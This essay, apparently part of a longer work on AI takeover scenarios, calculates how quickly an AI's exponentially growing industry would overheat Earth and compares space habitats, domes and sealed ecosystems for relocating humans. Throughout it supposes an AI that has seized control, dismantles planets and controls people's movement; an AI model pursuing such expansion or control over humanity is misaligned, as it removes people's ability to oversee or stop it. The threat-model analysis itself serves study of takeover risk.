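Balbi and Lingam, who consider civilisations like ours, conclude that a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth if energy use rose by around 1% a year. An AI that doubled its industry every seven months, the average pace in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, would reach the first danger point in about five years. If it doubled its industry every month, it would reach that point in nine months.

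The real limits are probably somewhat lower. In Balbi and Lingam's comparison, their equation gave 0.36 K of warming, while a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The equation leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. They also put the ceiling on a planet's energy use at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. This is harder to accept, because it amounts to at most 10¹⁵ watts, which would warm Earth by less than 1 K according to their own heat balance.

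In a very fast takeover, the oceans' slow warming would give people a little more time. The equation gives Earth's eventual temperature, but 20 watts per square metre would take about four years to warm the top 100 metres of water by 6 K. If the AI's industry doubled every month, it could exceed the limit for a few months and then move off the planet before the seas had warmed much. Land far from the coast would warm faster, so relying on this delay would be dangerous.

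Redwood Research gives the example of an AI boiling the oceans. Doing this in ten years would take about 10¹⁹ watts, some 70 times the power of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Everyone outside a shelter would die of heat long before the oceans boiled.

Solar power on the ground produces less extra heat than nuclear reactors or fossil fuels because most of the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam show that perfectly black panels add only the heat from light that the surface would otherwise have reflected, which is 30% of what they collect. The AI could therefore cover a fifth of the planet with panels before warming it by 6 K. That area equals about two thirds of all land, so the panels would crowd out farms and forests before the heat became intolerable. Power beamed down from space would all become extra heat.

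### Heat from a swarm beyond Earth's orbit

An AI could also build its swarm outside Earth's orbit. Sunlight would then reach Earth without needing a gap in the swarm, but the swarm would surround Earth and warm it. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could persist alongside a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm there would raise Earth's temperature by 140 K.

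Peters's compromise is a partial sphere of solar panels at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon and generate 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts of electricity, 4% of the Sun's output, while warming Earth by less than 3 K. pv magazine reports that the panels cover 22% of the sphere, so they would catch 22% of the Sun's light and turn a little under a fifth of it into electricity.

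A complete sphere is much worse because it radiates heat at Earth from the whole sky. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so at 2.13 AU it is 1,361 ÷ 2.13², or 300 watts per square metre. A complete black shell must radiate that much from its outer face to shed the energy it absorbs, which puts its temperature at 270 K. Its inner face is just as warm and also radiates 300 watts per square metre. Every square metre of Earth receives this in addition to the 240 watts of sunlight it absorbs on average. Earth must then radiate 540 watts per square metre instead of 240, which raises its effective temperature (the temperature at which a black body would radiate that much) from 255 K to about 312 K.

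That is a rise of 57 K, much less than 140 K. Some of the difference comes from the greenhouse effect, which keeps the surface warmer than the effective temperature. If this effect amplified the heating in the same proportion as now, the surface would warm by 65 K, to 353 K. For a rise of 140 K, the shell would have to send Earth about 930 watts per square metre, three times as much as in the simple calculation.

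Solar cells could trap more heat than a black shell because they reflect some sunlight back across the inside of the sphere, where Earth may absorb it. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) includes these repeated crossings in its radiation model. But to explain the whole difference, the cells would have to reflect about three quarters of the sunlight, which would make them very poor solar cells. A sphere closer to Earth is a likelier explanation. A black shell at 1.2 AU would supply the 930 watts without any reflection, and Universe Today doesn't say that the 140 K applies to a sphere at 2.13 AU. Either way, a complete sphere anywhere near these distances would make Earth uninhabitable.

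The heat reaching Earth from a partial sphere depends on how much of the sky the sphere covers. If black panels cover a fraction f of a sphere at 2.13 AU and radiate equally from both faces, they add 300f/(2 − f) watts per square metre at Earth. Each panel absorbs 300 watts per square metre of sunlight, plus some of the heat that other panels radiate inward. The rest of that heat escapes through the gaps.

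| Share of the sphere covered | Heat added at Earth (W/m²) | Surface warming |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 2 K |
| 22% | 37 | 10 K |
| 50% | 100 | 26 K |
| 100% | 300 | 65 K |

Peters's figure of less than 3 K for 22% coverage is therefore too low for panels that are black on both sides. It would be right if the panels sent only about an eighth of their heat inward, which is plausible for his design because it cools the cells with a black coating on the outside.

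The 4% limit seems to come from the supply of silicon rather than from heat, since heat depends on how the panels are built. Peters derives the partial sphere from the materials available in the solar system. His silicon would cover 22% of the sphere in a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick, close to the thickness of ordinary solar cells today. The same silicon could cover the entire sphere if the cells were a little over a fifth as thick. An AI that could make such cells would be limited by heat instead, and would reach that limit soon, because doubling the coverage more than doubles the warming.

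Scarce silicon could also give an AI a reason to want Earth, since silicon makes up about 15% of the planet's mass, enough for seven of Peters's partial spheres. But an AI able to dismantle planets could presumably make thinner solar cells, which would remove that reason.

### Shades, radiators and roofs

Balbi and Lingam mention several ways to offset waste heat by reducing the sunlight that reaches Earth, including shades in space and reflective particles in the atmosphere. A shade that blocked 10% of sunlight would allow 24 watts per square metre of waste heat, about 600 times humanity's present energy use, but plants would get 10% less light. Blocking 20% would double the allowance, but a growing AI would use up the increase in a single doubling of its energy use.

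A shade that blocked infrared but let visible light through would work better. Infrared carries about half of the energy in sunlight, and plants can't use it for photosynthesis. An AI could replace it with roughly 120 watts per square metre of waste heat. That would allow about 3,000 times humanity's present energy use with little change in average temperature, though the heat would come from factories instead of the sky, and winds and rainfall would probably shift.

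Balbi and Lingam also mention moving Earth to a wider orbit. To offset 20 watts per square metre, the AI would have to move it outward by nearly 5%, which would take about half as much energy as dismantling the planet. A shade could offset the same amount with a tiny fraction of the effort.

No sunshade could keep Earth from warming inside a complete black sphere 2.13 AU from the Sun. The sphere would add 300 watts per square metre, more than Earth now absorbs from the Sun, so Earth would end up warmer than today even if the shade blocked all sunlight. Wrapping Earth in a heat shield would not help either, because the shield would also trap the planet's own heat. A complete sphere about 12 AU from the Sun, beyond Saturn, could keep the warming below 3 K, but it would need more than 30 times the area.

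Radiators that send heat only outward would solve the problem for a swarm beyond Earth's orbit. An inner surface that radiates poorly is enough for a partial sphere, where stray heat escapes through the gaps, but it eventually makes no difference in a complete sphere, where heat builds up until the interior matches the temperature of the walls. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* describes how optical circulators, which send light along different paths depending on its direction, could let a collector accept sunlight from inside and release all its heat outside. Physics permits this, but nobody has built anything like it on the scale of a planet or a star.

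Moving industry off Earth leaves the most room for growth. Balbi and Lingam suggest using open space or uninhabitable worlds, which can get as hot as the machinery there tolerates. The AI wouldn't have to leave Earth immediately. It could use about 250 times as much energy on Earth as humanity does now while keeping warming within 3 K, enough to build a large first fleet of factories for the Moon and Mercury. This makes a delay of a few years more plausible than if the AI had to start in space with almost nothing. Still, Peters's partial swarm would produce 3 billion times as much power as the AI could use on Earth within that limit, so an ambitious AI has to leave soon whether or not it cares about people.

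The AI could instead protect only one region and let the rest of the planet heat up. Suppose it put a roof over a million square kilometres, about the area of Egypt, and kept the inside at 295 K while the outside rose to 330 K. It would have to remove around 250 watts of heat per square metre, mostly from daylight. Ideal heat pumps would need about 30 watts per square metre to do this, or 3 × 10¹³ watts in total, roughly one and a half times the power humanity uses now. Real pumps might need two or three times as much.

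The AI would have the resources to build a roofed reserve, but it would gain little from doing so. Letting the planet warm by 42 K instead of 6 K would allow about eight times as much industry, or three more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that adds less than two years of growth on Earth before the AI has to leave anyway. If industry kept growing until the oceans boiled away, the steam would press on the roof with about 270 times today's air pressure. A roofed reserve therefore makes sense mainly for an AI that is in an extreme hurry or wants Earth's surface for its own sake.

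### Lighting Earth without the Sun

Some AIs might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. Removing all of it would take more energy than the Sun now emits in 20 million years, even if the heat already stored inside the Sun helped. An AI could speed this up by fusing a small part of the hydrogen it removed. To finish in 10,000 years, it would have to use about 2,400 times the Sun's present power. If even 1% of that escaped as heat in all directions, Earth would receive 24 times as much energy as it now gets from the Sun. People could hardly stay on Earth during the work unless the AI shielded the planet or moved it far away.

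The AI would then have to supply the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of light that Earth intercepts. At perfect efficiency, this would require fusing about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second. A billion years of daylight would use about four trillionths of the Sun's mass, or perhaps ten times that with inefficient lamps. The AI could use less light by leaving out the infrared and warming the planet with waste heat instead.

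Replacing the Sun would take more than supplying light. The AI would also have to imitate day, night and the seasons, and keep Earth from drifting away as the Sun's mass disappeared. The Moon would still raise tides, but the Sun's smaller contribution would be gone. The lamps would have to keep working for as long as anyone lived there. If they failed, the surface would freeze within months, though the deep ocean could stay liquid for centuries.

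## Engineering designs for rotating habitats and domes

An AI that moved people off Earth would not have to keep the planet cool, but it would have to replace what Earth provides. Gravity and protection from radiation need by far the most material. About 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie beneath each square metre of Earth's surface. *Natural illumination solution for rotating space settlements* (Janhunen, 2018) puts the wall of a rotating habitat at about 10 tonnes per square metre of sunlit living area, about a millionth as much. Pekka Janhunen, a researcher at the Finnish Meteorological Institute, has designed several such habitats.

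### Gravity from spin

The strength of the artificial gravity in a rotating habitat is

a = ω²r

where a is the acceleration, r is the distance from the centre to the floor, and ω is the rate of spin in radians per second (a full turn is 2π radians). At two turns a minute, ω is 4π/60, or 0.2094. To match Earth's gravity of 9.81 metres per second squared, r must be 9.81 ÷ 0.2094², or 224 metres. Halving the rate of spin quadruples the radius to 895 metres, and this is why the Stanford ring, which turns once a minute, is so large.

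Spin imitates gravity imperfectly. At two turns a minute, the floor moves at 47 metres a second, so a person running at 5 metres a second would feel about a fifth heavier when running with the spin and about a fifth lighter when running against it. In the slower Stanford ring, a person who jumped half a metre would land 5 centimetres to one side, according to *Human Needs in Space*, a chapter of the 1975 study republished by the National Space Society. Turning one's head can also make still objects seem to move, which causes nausea.

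Designers disagree about how much spin people can live with. The 1975 group thought most people could adapt to three turns a minute, but chose one because many residents would commute between the ring and weightless workshops. Jensen (2024), in *Design Limits on Large Space Stations*, allows two. Globus, Covey and Faber (2017), in *Space Settlement*, found little research to support that limit, and think settlers would adapt to four within a day or so. A habitat turning four times a minute needs a radius of only 56 metres.

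The research they all rely on comes from rotating rooms on Earth. There the subject's body usually lies along the axis of spin instead of across it, and the inner ear still uses Earth's gravity to sense which way is down, so the results may not apply in space. This uncertainty would matter less to a custodian AI than to a human space agency because, with plenty of material, the AI could build large habitats that turn slowly and avoid most of the problem.

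### Why shielding makes up most of the mass

Cosmic rays, fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system, do more harm behind a thin wall than behind none, because they smash atoms in the wall and release a spray of new particles. The 1975 group considered deflecting the rays with magnets, but calculated that the magnets' structure, at half a tonne per square metre, would raise the residents' dose. In another chapter on the National Space Society's website, the group chose a thick layer of lunar soil.

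*Shielded Dumbbell L5 Settlement* (Janhunen, 2020) describes a later design with a wall 3.5 metres thick that weighs 9 tonnes per square metre. The wall has an outer steel shell, followed by 3.3 metres of asteroid rock that stops most of the radiation. Inside the rock layer, 18 centimetres of water slows the neutrons knocked out of the rock, and a very thin layer of boron absorbs them. Residents would receive at most 20 millisieverts a year, several times the natural dose on Earth. The wall makes up 97% of the mass of a settlement for 200 people.

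The 1975 group used 4.5 tonnes of shielding per square metre and expected a radiation dose of 5 millisieverts. Janhunen used newer NASA software and got a higher dose even with twice the thickness, so the older designs are probably too light. With his wall, the Stanford ring would weigh almost twice as much.

Larger habitats need less shielding per person because wall area grows more slowly than volume. In a sphere full of people, the shielding per person falls with the cube root of the population. Increasing the population 5,000-fold, from 200 to a million, therefore cuts the shielding by a factor of 17, from 432 tonnes per person to about 25. Adding roughly 11 tonnes of structure per person gives a total that agrees with Janhunen's figure of 35 tonnes.

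That figure is probably too low for a decent life. In their 1977 study of how design standards affect habitat weight, Bock, Lambrou and Simon allow 53 tonnes per person just for the interior of a habitat that grows its own food, mostly soil, buildings, machinery and water. Janhunen allows about 2.5 tonnes for everything other than shielding and structure.

Globus and his co-authors avoid the need for the shield by keeping the habitat close to Earth. The planet and its magnetic field block most of the radiation in equatorial orbits below about 500 kilometres. In their model, a shielded cylinder in deep space needs 519 tonnes per person, while smaller cylinders in low orbit, turning three or four times a minute, need 17 to 19 tonnes.

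This design wouldn't work for everyone. The smallest version is 112 metres wide and holds 490 people, so 8.3 billion people would need 17 million of them. In a single line orbiting above the equator, each would have less than 3 metres of space, far less than its width. The design also depends on Earth staying in place, so it would be no use to an AI that wants to dismantle the planet. It could suit a few thousand survivors or serve as a stop on the way elsewhere.

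### What life each design offers

The Stanford ring would be a dense small town. In the National Space Society's *A Tour of the Colony*, another chapter of the study, a visitor stays in a 49-square-metre apartment, walks past dwarf apple and peach trees, and eats chicken, peas and rice. There is almost no wood or plastic because the Moon lacks the carbon to make them. Each resident has 67 square metres of ground, farms included, compared with 98 in New York City and 38 in Manhattan. The ring would be a little over 5 kilometres around.

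O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, proposes far roomier habitats. His largest cylinders are 6.4 kilometres across and contain forests, lakes and mountains, with clouds forming more than a kilometre above the ground. Farms are in separate, smaller cylinders. He says a pair could house anywhere from 200,000 people in open country to 20 million in a crowded city.

Janhunen's dumbbell habitat is more like a ship. Two spheres, each 33 metres across inside, swing around each other at opposite ends of a truss. Each has ten floors with 3-metre ceilings and houses 100 people. Robots grow the food in artificially lit greenhouses outside the shield. A tube containing a road links the spheres, but travelling anywhere else requires a spacecraft.

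In *Terraforming the dwarf planet*, Janhunen (2020) starts from how people would like to live. He proposes cylinders a kilometre in radius, built from the rock and ice of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. They would have enough soil for trees (1.5 metres), as much sunlight as southern Germany, and a population density similar to that of the Netherlands. He rejects thin air of pure oxygen partly because insects and birds would struggle to fly in it, and he thinks people would miss the birds. The main drawback is that the ceiling is only 50 metres up.

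*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) proposes sending four robots to an asteroid, where they would make thousands of copies of themselves and turn the asteroid into a station in 12 years. The top floor would be open parkland with views of up to 6 kilometres, with 17 more floors beneath it. Jensen cites findings that people in high-rise housing have more mental health problems and fewer good social contacts, but believes careful planning can prevent this.

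| Design | People | Area per person | Mass per person | Power per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford torus | 10,000 | 67 m² | 1,070 t | 5 kW of electricity, plus sunlight |
| O'Neill's largest pair, roomy | 200,000 | 3,200 m² | 48,000 t | up to 120 kW |
| O'Neill's largest pair, full | 20 million | 32 m² | 480 t | over 1 kW |
| Janhunen's dumbbell, small | 200 | 60 m² | 446 t | 16 kW for food |
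| Janhunen's dumbbell, large | 1 million | 60 m² | 35 t | 16 kW for food |
| Janhunen's Ceres cylinders | 56,700 each | 2,000 m² | 9,800 t | 156 kW |
| Jensen's asteroid station | 700,000 | 65 m² or more | about 3,700 t | – |

Two of the masses are rough calculations. O'Neill's is his average of 7.5 tonnes per square metre of cylinder wall multiplied by the area of the walls, excluding the air and the separate farms. Jensen's covers only the station's outer shell, which is 20 metres thick. His station has room for many more than 700,000 people, and with 10 million the shell's mass would be about 260 tonnes per person.

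The 1975 study also includes a cylinder for 820,000 people, but it seems to understate the mass at 98 tonnes per person. The listed shield of 23 million tonnes would put only 0.4 tonnes on each square metre of the hull, less than a tenth of the study's own standard. With the standard shield, the cylinder's total mass would be about 400 tonnes per person.

Space and greenery account for most of the difference in mass between the designs. A Ceres resident has 33 times as much area as a dumbbell resident and needs 22 times as much mass. The soil and plants alone come to about 2,500 tonnes per person, five times the entire mass of the small dumbbell. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive would have little reason to provide them.

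Travel between habitats depends on their arrangement. O'Neill's engineless vehicles would detach from a spinning cylinder at the right moment and coast to its twin in nine minutes. Similar vehicles launched by cable could cross a cluster housing 4 billion people in seven hours. Janhunen points out that settlements in separate orbits around the Sun would drift apart until trips took months. He therefore attaches his Ceres cylinders to one enormous frame, with tunnels between them. The frame adds less than 1% to the mass, so linking communities would use very little of an AI's resources. But the AI would control every tunnel and could close them at any time.

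### Housing everyone

Earth has 7.2 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of matter for each person alive, and habitats need far less. The table multiplies the mass per person by 8.3 billion people.

| Design | Mass for everyone | Earth's mass divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Large dumbbells | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ kg | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Small dumbbells | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ kg | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Stanford toruses | 8.9 × 10¹⁵ kg | 7 × 10⁸ |
| Ceres cylinders | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ kg | 7 × 10⁷ |

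Moving people to space habitats instead of leaving them on Earth would use roughly 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ times less matter. Even the Ceres cylinders would use less than a ten-thousandth of Ceres's mass.

A commenter on an online forum suggested that a space station with an apartment for everybody would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, a billionth of Earth's volume. At the density of asteroid rock, that is 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or a little over 300 tonnes per person. This is between the masses per person for the small and large dumbbells, so the estimate is sound for apartments. Homes with trees and countryside would take about 30 times as much material.

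The difference between the habitat's mass and Earth's is much greater for a small group of survivors. By Janhunen's scaling, a dumbbell habitat for 5,000 people would need around 160 tonnes per person, or 800,000 tonnes in total. That is a little more than the fully loaded weight of the largest oil tanker ever built. Earth is 7 × 10¹⁵ times heavier than the habitat.

The saving in sunlight is much smaller. Earth intercepts 21 megawatts for each person, while a Ceres resident uses 156 kilowatts, which is 135 times less. The dumbbell uses 16 kilowatts of electricity per resident to grow food, and Janhunen provides twice as many solar panels as this requires, to power other things. If the panels turn a fifth of the light into electricity, each resident needs about 160 kilowatts of sunlight, almost the same as on Ceres. Comparing the 16 kilowatts directly with Earth's sunlight gives a factor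 of 1,300, but this leaves out the extra panels and the conversion losses. A factor of 1,000 is therefore possible only with much better panels or more efficient food production.

Habitats save less sunlight than matter because builders can leave out the rock beneath the soil, but plants still need light. Most of the saving in sunlight comes from giving each person less room. Earth has about 61,000 square metres of surface per person, including oceans, compared with 2,000 in the Ceres cylinders.

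An AI would gain very little from the sunlight it saved by moving humans off Earth. Leaving Earth in sunlight takes 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and housing everyone in Ceres cylinders would take 3.4 × 10⁻¹². Both amounts are negligible compared with what an ambitious AI could lose through delay, so the time needed for the move matters more than the sunlight saved.

### Moving people off Earth

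To escape Earth's gravity, an object must reach 11.2 kilometres a second. The energy needed per kilogram is half the square of that speed, or 63 megajoules. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, that is 4.4 gigajoules, about as much energy as 130 litres of petrol contain. Lifting everybody would take 3.7 × 10¹⁹ joules, which Earth receives from the Sun in less than four minutes.

Real rockets are much less efficient because they must also lift their own fuel. If each passenger needed 50 tonnes of propellant containing 10 megajoules per kilogram, launching everyone would take 4 × 10²¹ joules. That is six to seven years of humanity's present energy use, including the heat lost in power stations and engines, but only seven hours of the sunlight reaching Earth. Burning it all in a month would add about 3 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, which Earth could tolerate for so short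 a time. Building the habitats would take more energy than the launches. Janhunen estimates 10¹³ joules per person for the Ceres cylinders, or 8 × 10²² for everyone, which is less than six days of the sunlight reaching Earth.

The main obstacle is moving people fast enough. Emptying Earth in a month would mean launching 3,200 people a second, the same rate at which shelters would have to take people in. The world's airlines carry roughly 160 passengers a second, and fewer than a thousand people have ever reached orbit. With 100 passengers per ship, as in the 1975 study, an AI would have to launch 32 ships a second. The journey in that study takes five days, so 14 million ships would be carrying 1.4 billion people at any moment.

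The passengers would also slow the move. The study's colonists are healthy volunteers, mostly aged between 18 and 40, who go through weeks of quarantine and medical tests. A custodian AI would have to move newborns, hospital patients and people who refused to go. Some would die from the strain of launch unless the AI found a gentler method.

Janhunen calculates that the first Ceres cylinders could be ready in 22 years if solar power there doubled every four months. After that, his space elevators could lift enough material to house 280 million new residents a year. At that rate, housing everyone would take another 30 years, with about nine people leaving Earth every second. Earth's population currently grows by about two people a second, so the number of people on Earth would fall, but slowly.

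Those limits come from one design, and an AI could build more elevators or use many asteroids at once. Janhunen expects solving technical problems and transporting people to take longer than the physics requires. Even a much faster programme would probably last years, so a custodian AI in a hurry would gain little at first by choosing space. Moving only a few thousand survivors would avoid nearly all of this delay. At 32 ships a second, 5,000 people could leave in under two seconds, and even a single ship making the ten-day round trip could move them in less than a year and a half.

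### Domes on the Moon and Mars

Janhunen notes that people on the Moon or Mars could live in caves and lava tubes, which would need little steel. There is also enough land. The Moon has about 4,600 square metres of surface for each person now alive, and Mars has 17,000, nearly as much per person as Earth's dry land.

The clear glass domes shown in popular illustrations would not adequately protect long-term residents from radiation. Instruments on the surface have measured doses of around 240 millisieverts a year on Mars and 500 on the Moon, compared with the limit of 20 in Janhunen's designs. Bringing the dose down would take a roof weighing several tonnes per square metre. Daylight could enter only by reflecting off angled mirrors, like those the 1975 group designed for the Stanford ring, or through a very thick layer of clear ice or water.

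The air inside would help to hold up such a roof. At sea-level pressure, it pushes outwards with about 101,000 newtons on each square metre. A roof with a mass of 9 tonnes per square metre would press down with only 33,000 newtons per square metre on Mars and 15,000 on the Moon, so the builders would have to tie it down or pile on more rock. The roof's weight would balance the air pressure at about 27 tonnes per square metre on Mars and 62 on the Moon.

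Low gravity is much harder to fix. Astronauts in weightlessness lose 1 to 2% of the calcium in their bones each month, according to the 1975 study. Jensen writes that nobody knows whether the body can tolerate partial gravity in the long term. The longest anyone has spent in lunar gravity is about three days, during the last Apollo mission in 1972, and nobody has been to Mars.

Japanese researchers kept mice at lunar gravity in a centrifuge on the International Space Station, and reported in 2023 that this stopped their muscles from wasting but didn't stop the muscle fibres from changing type. Lunar gravity therefore seems to be better for mice than none, at least for a month, but it isn't a full substitute for Earth's.

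Less is known about having children in low gravity, where no mammal has gone from conception to adulthood. In 1979 Soviet scientists gave rats a chance to mate in orbit, but none of them gave birth. In late 2025 four mice spent two weeks on China's space station, and one of the females conceived after landing and had nine pups. This shows that a short flight did not make her infertile, but it did not test pregnancy in space.

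Janhunen considers low gravity a fundamental drawback of the Moon and Mars, especially for children, whose bones and muscles are still growing. He argues that children raised in a rotating habitat with full Earth gravity would be strong enough to visit Earth or move there as adults. Children raised in domes on the Moon or Mars might be too weak to do either, so a custodian AI that chose domes could confine the next generation there even if it allowed them to leave.

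Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, collect many objections to settling space in their 2023 book *A City on Mars*. They stress how little anyone knows about pregnancy and childhood away from Earth. They point to the sharp, clinging dust on the Moon, the toxic salts in Martian soil, and the difficulty of keeping a small sealed ecosystem alive. They add that a settlement might need an enormous population to make everything it uses, and that rival claims to territory could lead to conflict on Earth. They think even an Earth damaged by climate change and nuclear war would be a better home than Mars.

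Some of these objections would disappear after an AI takeover. A custodian AI could supply the domes, so the residents wouldn't need their own economy, and no rival governments would be left to fight over land. The biological objections would remain. An AI might overcome them through medicine, but it would have to learn how from animals or from the people in its care.

It could also build centrifuges on the ground. On Mars, a spinning bowl would need to add 0.93 of Earth's gravity sideways for people to feel their full Earth weight, and its floor would have to slope at 68 degrees. At two turns a minute, the bowl would be about 410 metres across. Residents would be living in a rotating habitat that also had to support its own weight, which removes most of the reason for choosing a planet. Janhunen rejects the same idea for the surface of Ceres, partly because the bearings would have to carry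 far more weight than in orbit.

Domes therefore make most sense for a custodian AI as a temporary measure or for a small number of people. Rotating habitats need more processed material, but they avoid a medical risk that nobody can yet measure.

### What nobody has tested

No one has lived in spin gravity. The nearest attempt with a crew was in 1966, when the Gemini 11 astronauts tethered their capsule to an empty rocket stage and set the two turning slowly, producing less than a thousandth of Earth's gravity for a few hours. Janhunen calls the quality of artificial gravity a fundamentally open question until crews try it in orbit, and he chose a radius of a kilometre for his Ceres cylinders as a precaution.

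Several parts of the designs are also untried. In the Stanford ring, the living quarters would move past the stationary shield at 87 metres a second, with a gap of only a metre or two. The 1975 group believed engineers could keep the two apart, but did not work out how. Janhunen's dumbbell grows its food outside the shield, and he says more research is needed on whether crops can withstand the radiation. His Ceres plan requires the dwarf planet to be at least 0.75% nitrogen, which no spacecraft has confirmed. All the designs assume that air, water and food can circulate for generations in a sealed space.

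An AI with good simulations and plenty of robots could probably settle the engineering questions within a few years. The biological questions would take longer because the AI would have to wait for children to grow up. It would need about 20 years to learn whether people raised in a habitat become healthy adults, and longer to learn whether they can have healthy children. During that time, it would be safer to keep most people on Earth.

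## Experiments with sealed ecosystems and isolated crews

The longest anyone has lived in a sealed space that recycles its air, water and food is two years, far short of the generations that habitat designs assume. Eight people did it in the early 1990s in Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in the Arizona desert. Its builders stocked it with a rainforest, a coral reef and a farm as a prototype for a colony on Mars. Other crews have recycled their air more reliably, but in systems that contained little life besides crops. Biosphere 2 is therefore still the main evidence on whether a custodian AI could bring natural ecosystems along with the people it moved.

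### Biosphere 2

The building covers 1.27 hectares, a little less than two football pitches, and encloses about 200,000 cubic metres. Specialists filled it with 3,800 species, according to Discover's *Life Under the Bubble*. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* lists 1,900 square metres of rainforest, 1,400 of desert, 850 of ocean and 2,500 of farmland. Four women and four men sealed themselves inside on 26 September 1991. Each had about 1,600 square metres, not much less than a resident of Janhunen's Ceres cylinders would have.

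By the first morning in Biosphere 2, carbon dioxide had reached 521 parts per million (ppm), 45% above the level outside. John Allen, who conceived the project, and Mark Nelson, one of the crew, report in *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (1999) that oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 18% in five months, and to 14.2% after 16 months. Because the site is more than a kilometre above sea level, the crew were getting as much oxygen as climbers at about 4,200 metres. They panted on the stairs, and their doctor had so much trouble adding up simple figures that he took himself off duty. In January 1993 tanker trucks began delivering 14 tonnes of liquid oxygen.

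The crew's breathing accounted for very little of the lost oxygen. About 15 tonnes had disappeared, but eight people use only about 3 tonnes in 16 months, and their crops would have returned most of that. The geochemist Wallace Broecker and his student Jeffrey Severinghaus found that soil bacteria were consuming the oxygen. The builders had wanted the soil to stay fertile for a century, so they had added large amounts of compost and muck from a cattle pond. Bacteria feeding on this material used up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it in the dim light behind the glass.

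Bacteria in Biosphere 2 turned oxygen into carbon dioxide, which should have reached nearly 70,000 ppm in the air, but the highest daily reading was about 4,200 ppm. In *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2*, Severinghaus and colleagues (1994) used carbon isotopes to trace the missing gas to the building's bare concrete. Calcium hydroxide in the concrete had reacted with the carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate, trapping carbon and oxygen where the plants could not use them.

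Builders can seal the concrete in a future habitat, but the small size of its carbon reservoirs is much harder to fix. *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (Nelson, 2018) reports that Earth's soil holds about twice as much carbon as its air, while the soil in Biosphere 2 held 5,000 times as much as the air above it. Bacteria would have to break down half the carbon in Earth's soil to double the carbon dioxide in the air, even ignoring what the oceans would absorb, but in Biosphere 2 they only had to break down one part in 5,000. Carbon stays in Earth's air for about three years before something takes it up. In Biosphere 2 it stayed for one to four days, so the carbon dioxide level could swing by 600 or 700 ppm in a day.

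Each crew member had roughly 26 tonnes of air, while Earth has 620,000 tonnes per person. A Ceres cylinder, with its 50-metre ceiling, would provide about 120 tonnes per person, but someone or something would still have to manage the air constantly, which nobody has to do on Earth.

Biosphere 2 also lacked some easily overlooked conditions that Earth provides. Ultraviolet light destroys nitrous oxide high in Earth's atmosphere. The greenhouse had no upper atmosphere, and its glass blocked more than 99% of ultraviolet light, so nitrous oxide rose by about 40 ppm a year. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *A desert experiment gone awry*, the gas became concentrated enough to threaten the crew's production of vitamin B12 and therefore their brain function. Trees that sway in the wind grow extra wood that braces them. Without wind, the trees in Biosphere 2 grew brittle and were liable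 to collapse.

More than a third of the species died out, including all the pollinating insects. *Half-Earth Socialism*, a book quoted in Anagora's *biosphere 2*, puts the losses at 19 of the 25 vertebrates and most of the 125 insects. The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests that the glass may have killed the pollinators by blocking the ultraviolet light bees need. Cockroaches and ants flourished, and morning glory vines smothered other plants, including food crops.

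Nelson points out that the designers included more species than they expected to survive, so that if one failed another could take over its role. This is a fair defence of many of the losses, but not of the loss of the pollinators, because the crops depended on them and no substitute was left.

Allen and Nelson say the enclosure still contained about 50% more plant matter at the end than at the start. The desert turned into scrub because it was too damp for cacti. Nearly two decades later, the biologist Matt Sullivan found that the water in the small ocean still had the chemistry and microbes of an ordinary coastal sea. Life in general coped well with being sealed in, but the crew could not maintain the mix of species the designers had chosen.

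The farm supplied 81% of the crew's food. Some of the rest came from a three-month supply that the managers had secretly stored inside beforehand (Zimmer, 2019). Staff also passed in seeds, vitamins, mouse traps and other supplies about twice a month. The crew lost an average of 16% of their body weight and ate so many sweet potatoes that their skin turned orange, although their blood pressure and cholesterol improved. In 1994 a second crew of seven grew all its own food for six months, so inexperience and unusually cloudy weather explain much of the first crew's hunger.

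In 1996 Joel Cohen and David Tilman concluded that nobody yet knew how to engineer the services that natural ecosystems provide for free, even though the builders of Biosphere 2 had spent about $200 million and had ample energy. The generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts, or 88 kilowatts per person. That is more than 35 times humanity's average use per person, even when that average includes the heat lost in power stations and engines. Much of the power went to cooling. Allen and Nelson had worried that a cooling failure on a summer day could push the temperature past 60°C within hours.

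### Crops without wilderness

Soviet researchers had already built a much simpler system, BIOS-3, a steel chamber of 315 cubic metres under the Institute of Biophysics in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia. Crews of two or three lived in it for up to six months at a time between 1972 and 1984. *Long-term experiments on man's stay in biological life-support system* (Gitelson, Terskov and colleagues, 1989) describes a run in which two people lived with 63 square metres of crops lit by lamps day and night. A later article from the same institute, *Closed Life Support Systems* (Gitelzon, Degermendzhi and Tikhomirov), reports that the crews recycled all their air and water and grew more than half their food.

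Beihang University in Beijing went further with Lunar Palace 1, a sealed set of cabins with 120 square metres of crops stacked in three layers. Two groups of four volunteers took turns living there for 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and the longest single stay was 200 days. They grew 35 kinds of plants, fermented their waste, and raised mealworms for protein. The plants and people kept the oxygen between 20.1% and 21.5% with no supply from outside. Without the plants, four people would have used up a third of the oxygen in two weeks.

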